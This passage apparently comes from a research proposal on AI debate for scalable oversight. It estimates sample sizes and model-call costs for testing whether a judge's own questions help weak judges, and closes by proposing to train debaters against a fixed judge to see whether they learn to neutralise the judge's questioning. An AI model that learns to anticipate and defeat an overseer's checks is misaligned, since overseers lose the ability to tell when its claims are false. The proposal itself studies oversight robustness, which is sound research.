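Detecting a change in the benefit of questioning takes more data than detecting the benefit itself. The change is a difference between two differences, so if the results for the two judges vary independently, its variance is about twice that of the benefit itself. Under the earlier assumption that verdicts differ on 20% of test questions, detecting a 3-point benefit takes about 1,740 debates per arm, and detecting a 3-point change in that benefit takes about 3,480. That is three times as many test questions as Kenton and colleagues used across all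 nine tasks.

The experiment would still be affordable, because all four judges could read the same debates except where they asked their own questions. With three rounds and two chances to ask, it would take about 240,000 model calls, compared with about 5 million for Kenton and colleagues. A second version should keep one judge and vary the debaters, since in practice the gap between them will widen as debaters improve.

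If the scaling claim is right, the judge's own questions will beat silent reading by at least as much for weak judges as for strong ones. If they also beat generic questions, the judge's knowledge of its own doubts helps. If weak judges benefit only from the stronger model's questions, it would be better for that model to ask them, provided it can be trusted. If even those questions don't help the weakest judge, it can't use the answers well enough, and training it to ask better questions won't be enough.

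Researchers could then train debaters under each condition against a fixed judge and track D as training continues. If the benefit of questioning disappears once the debaters learn what the judge will ask, it would be of little use for oversight, however large it was at the start.
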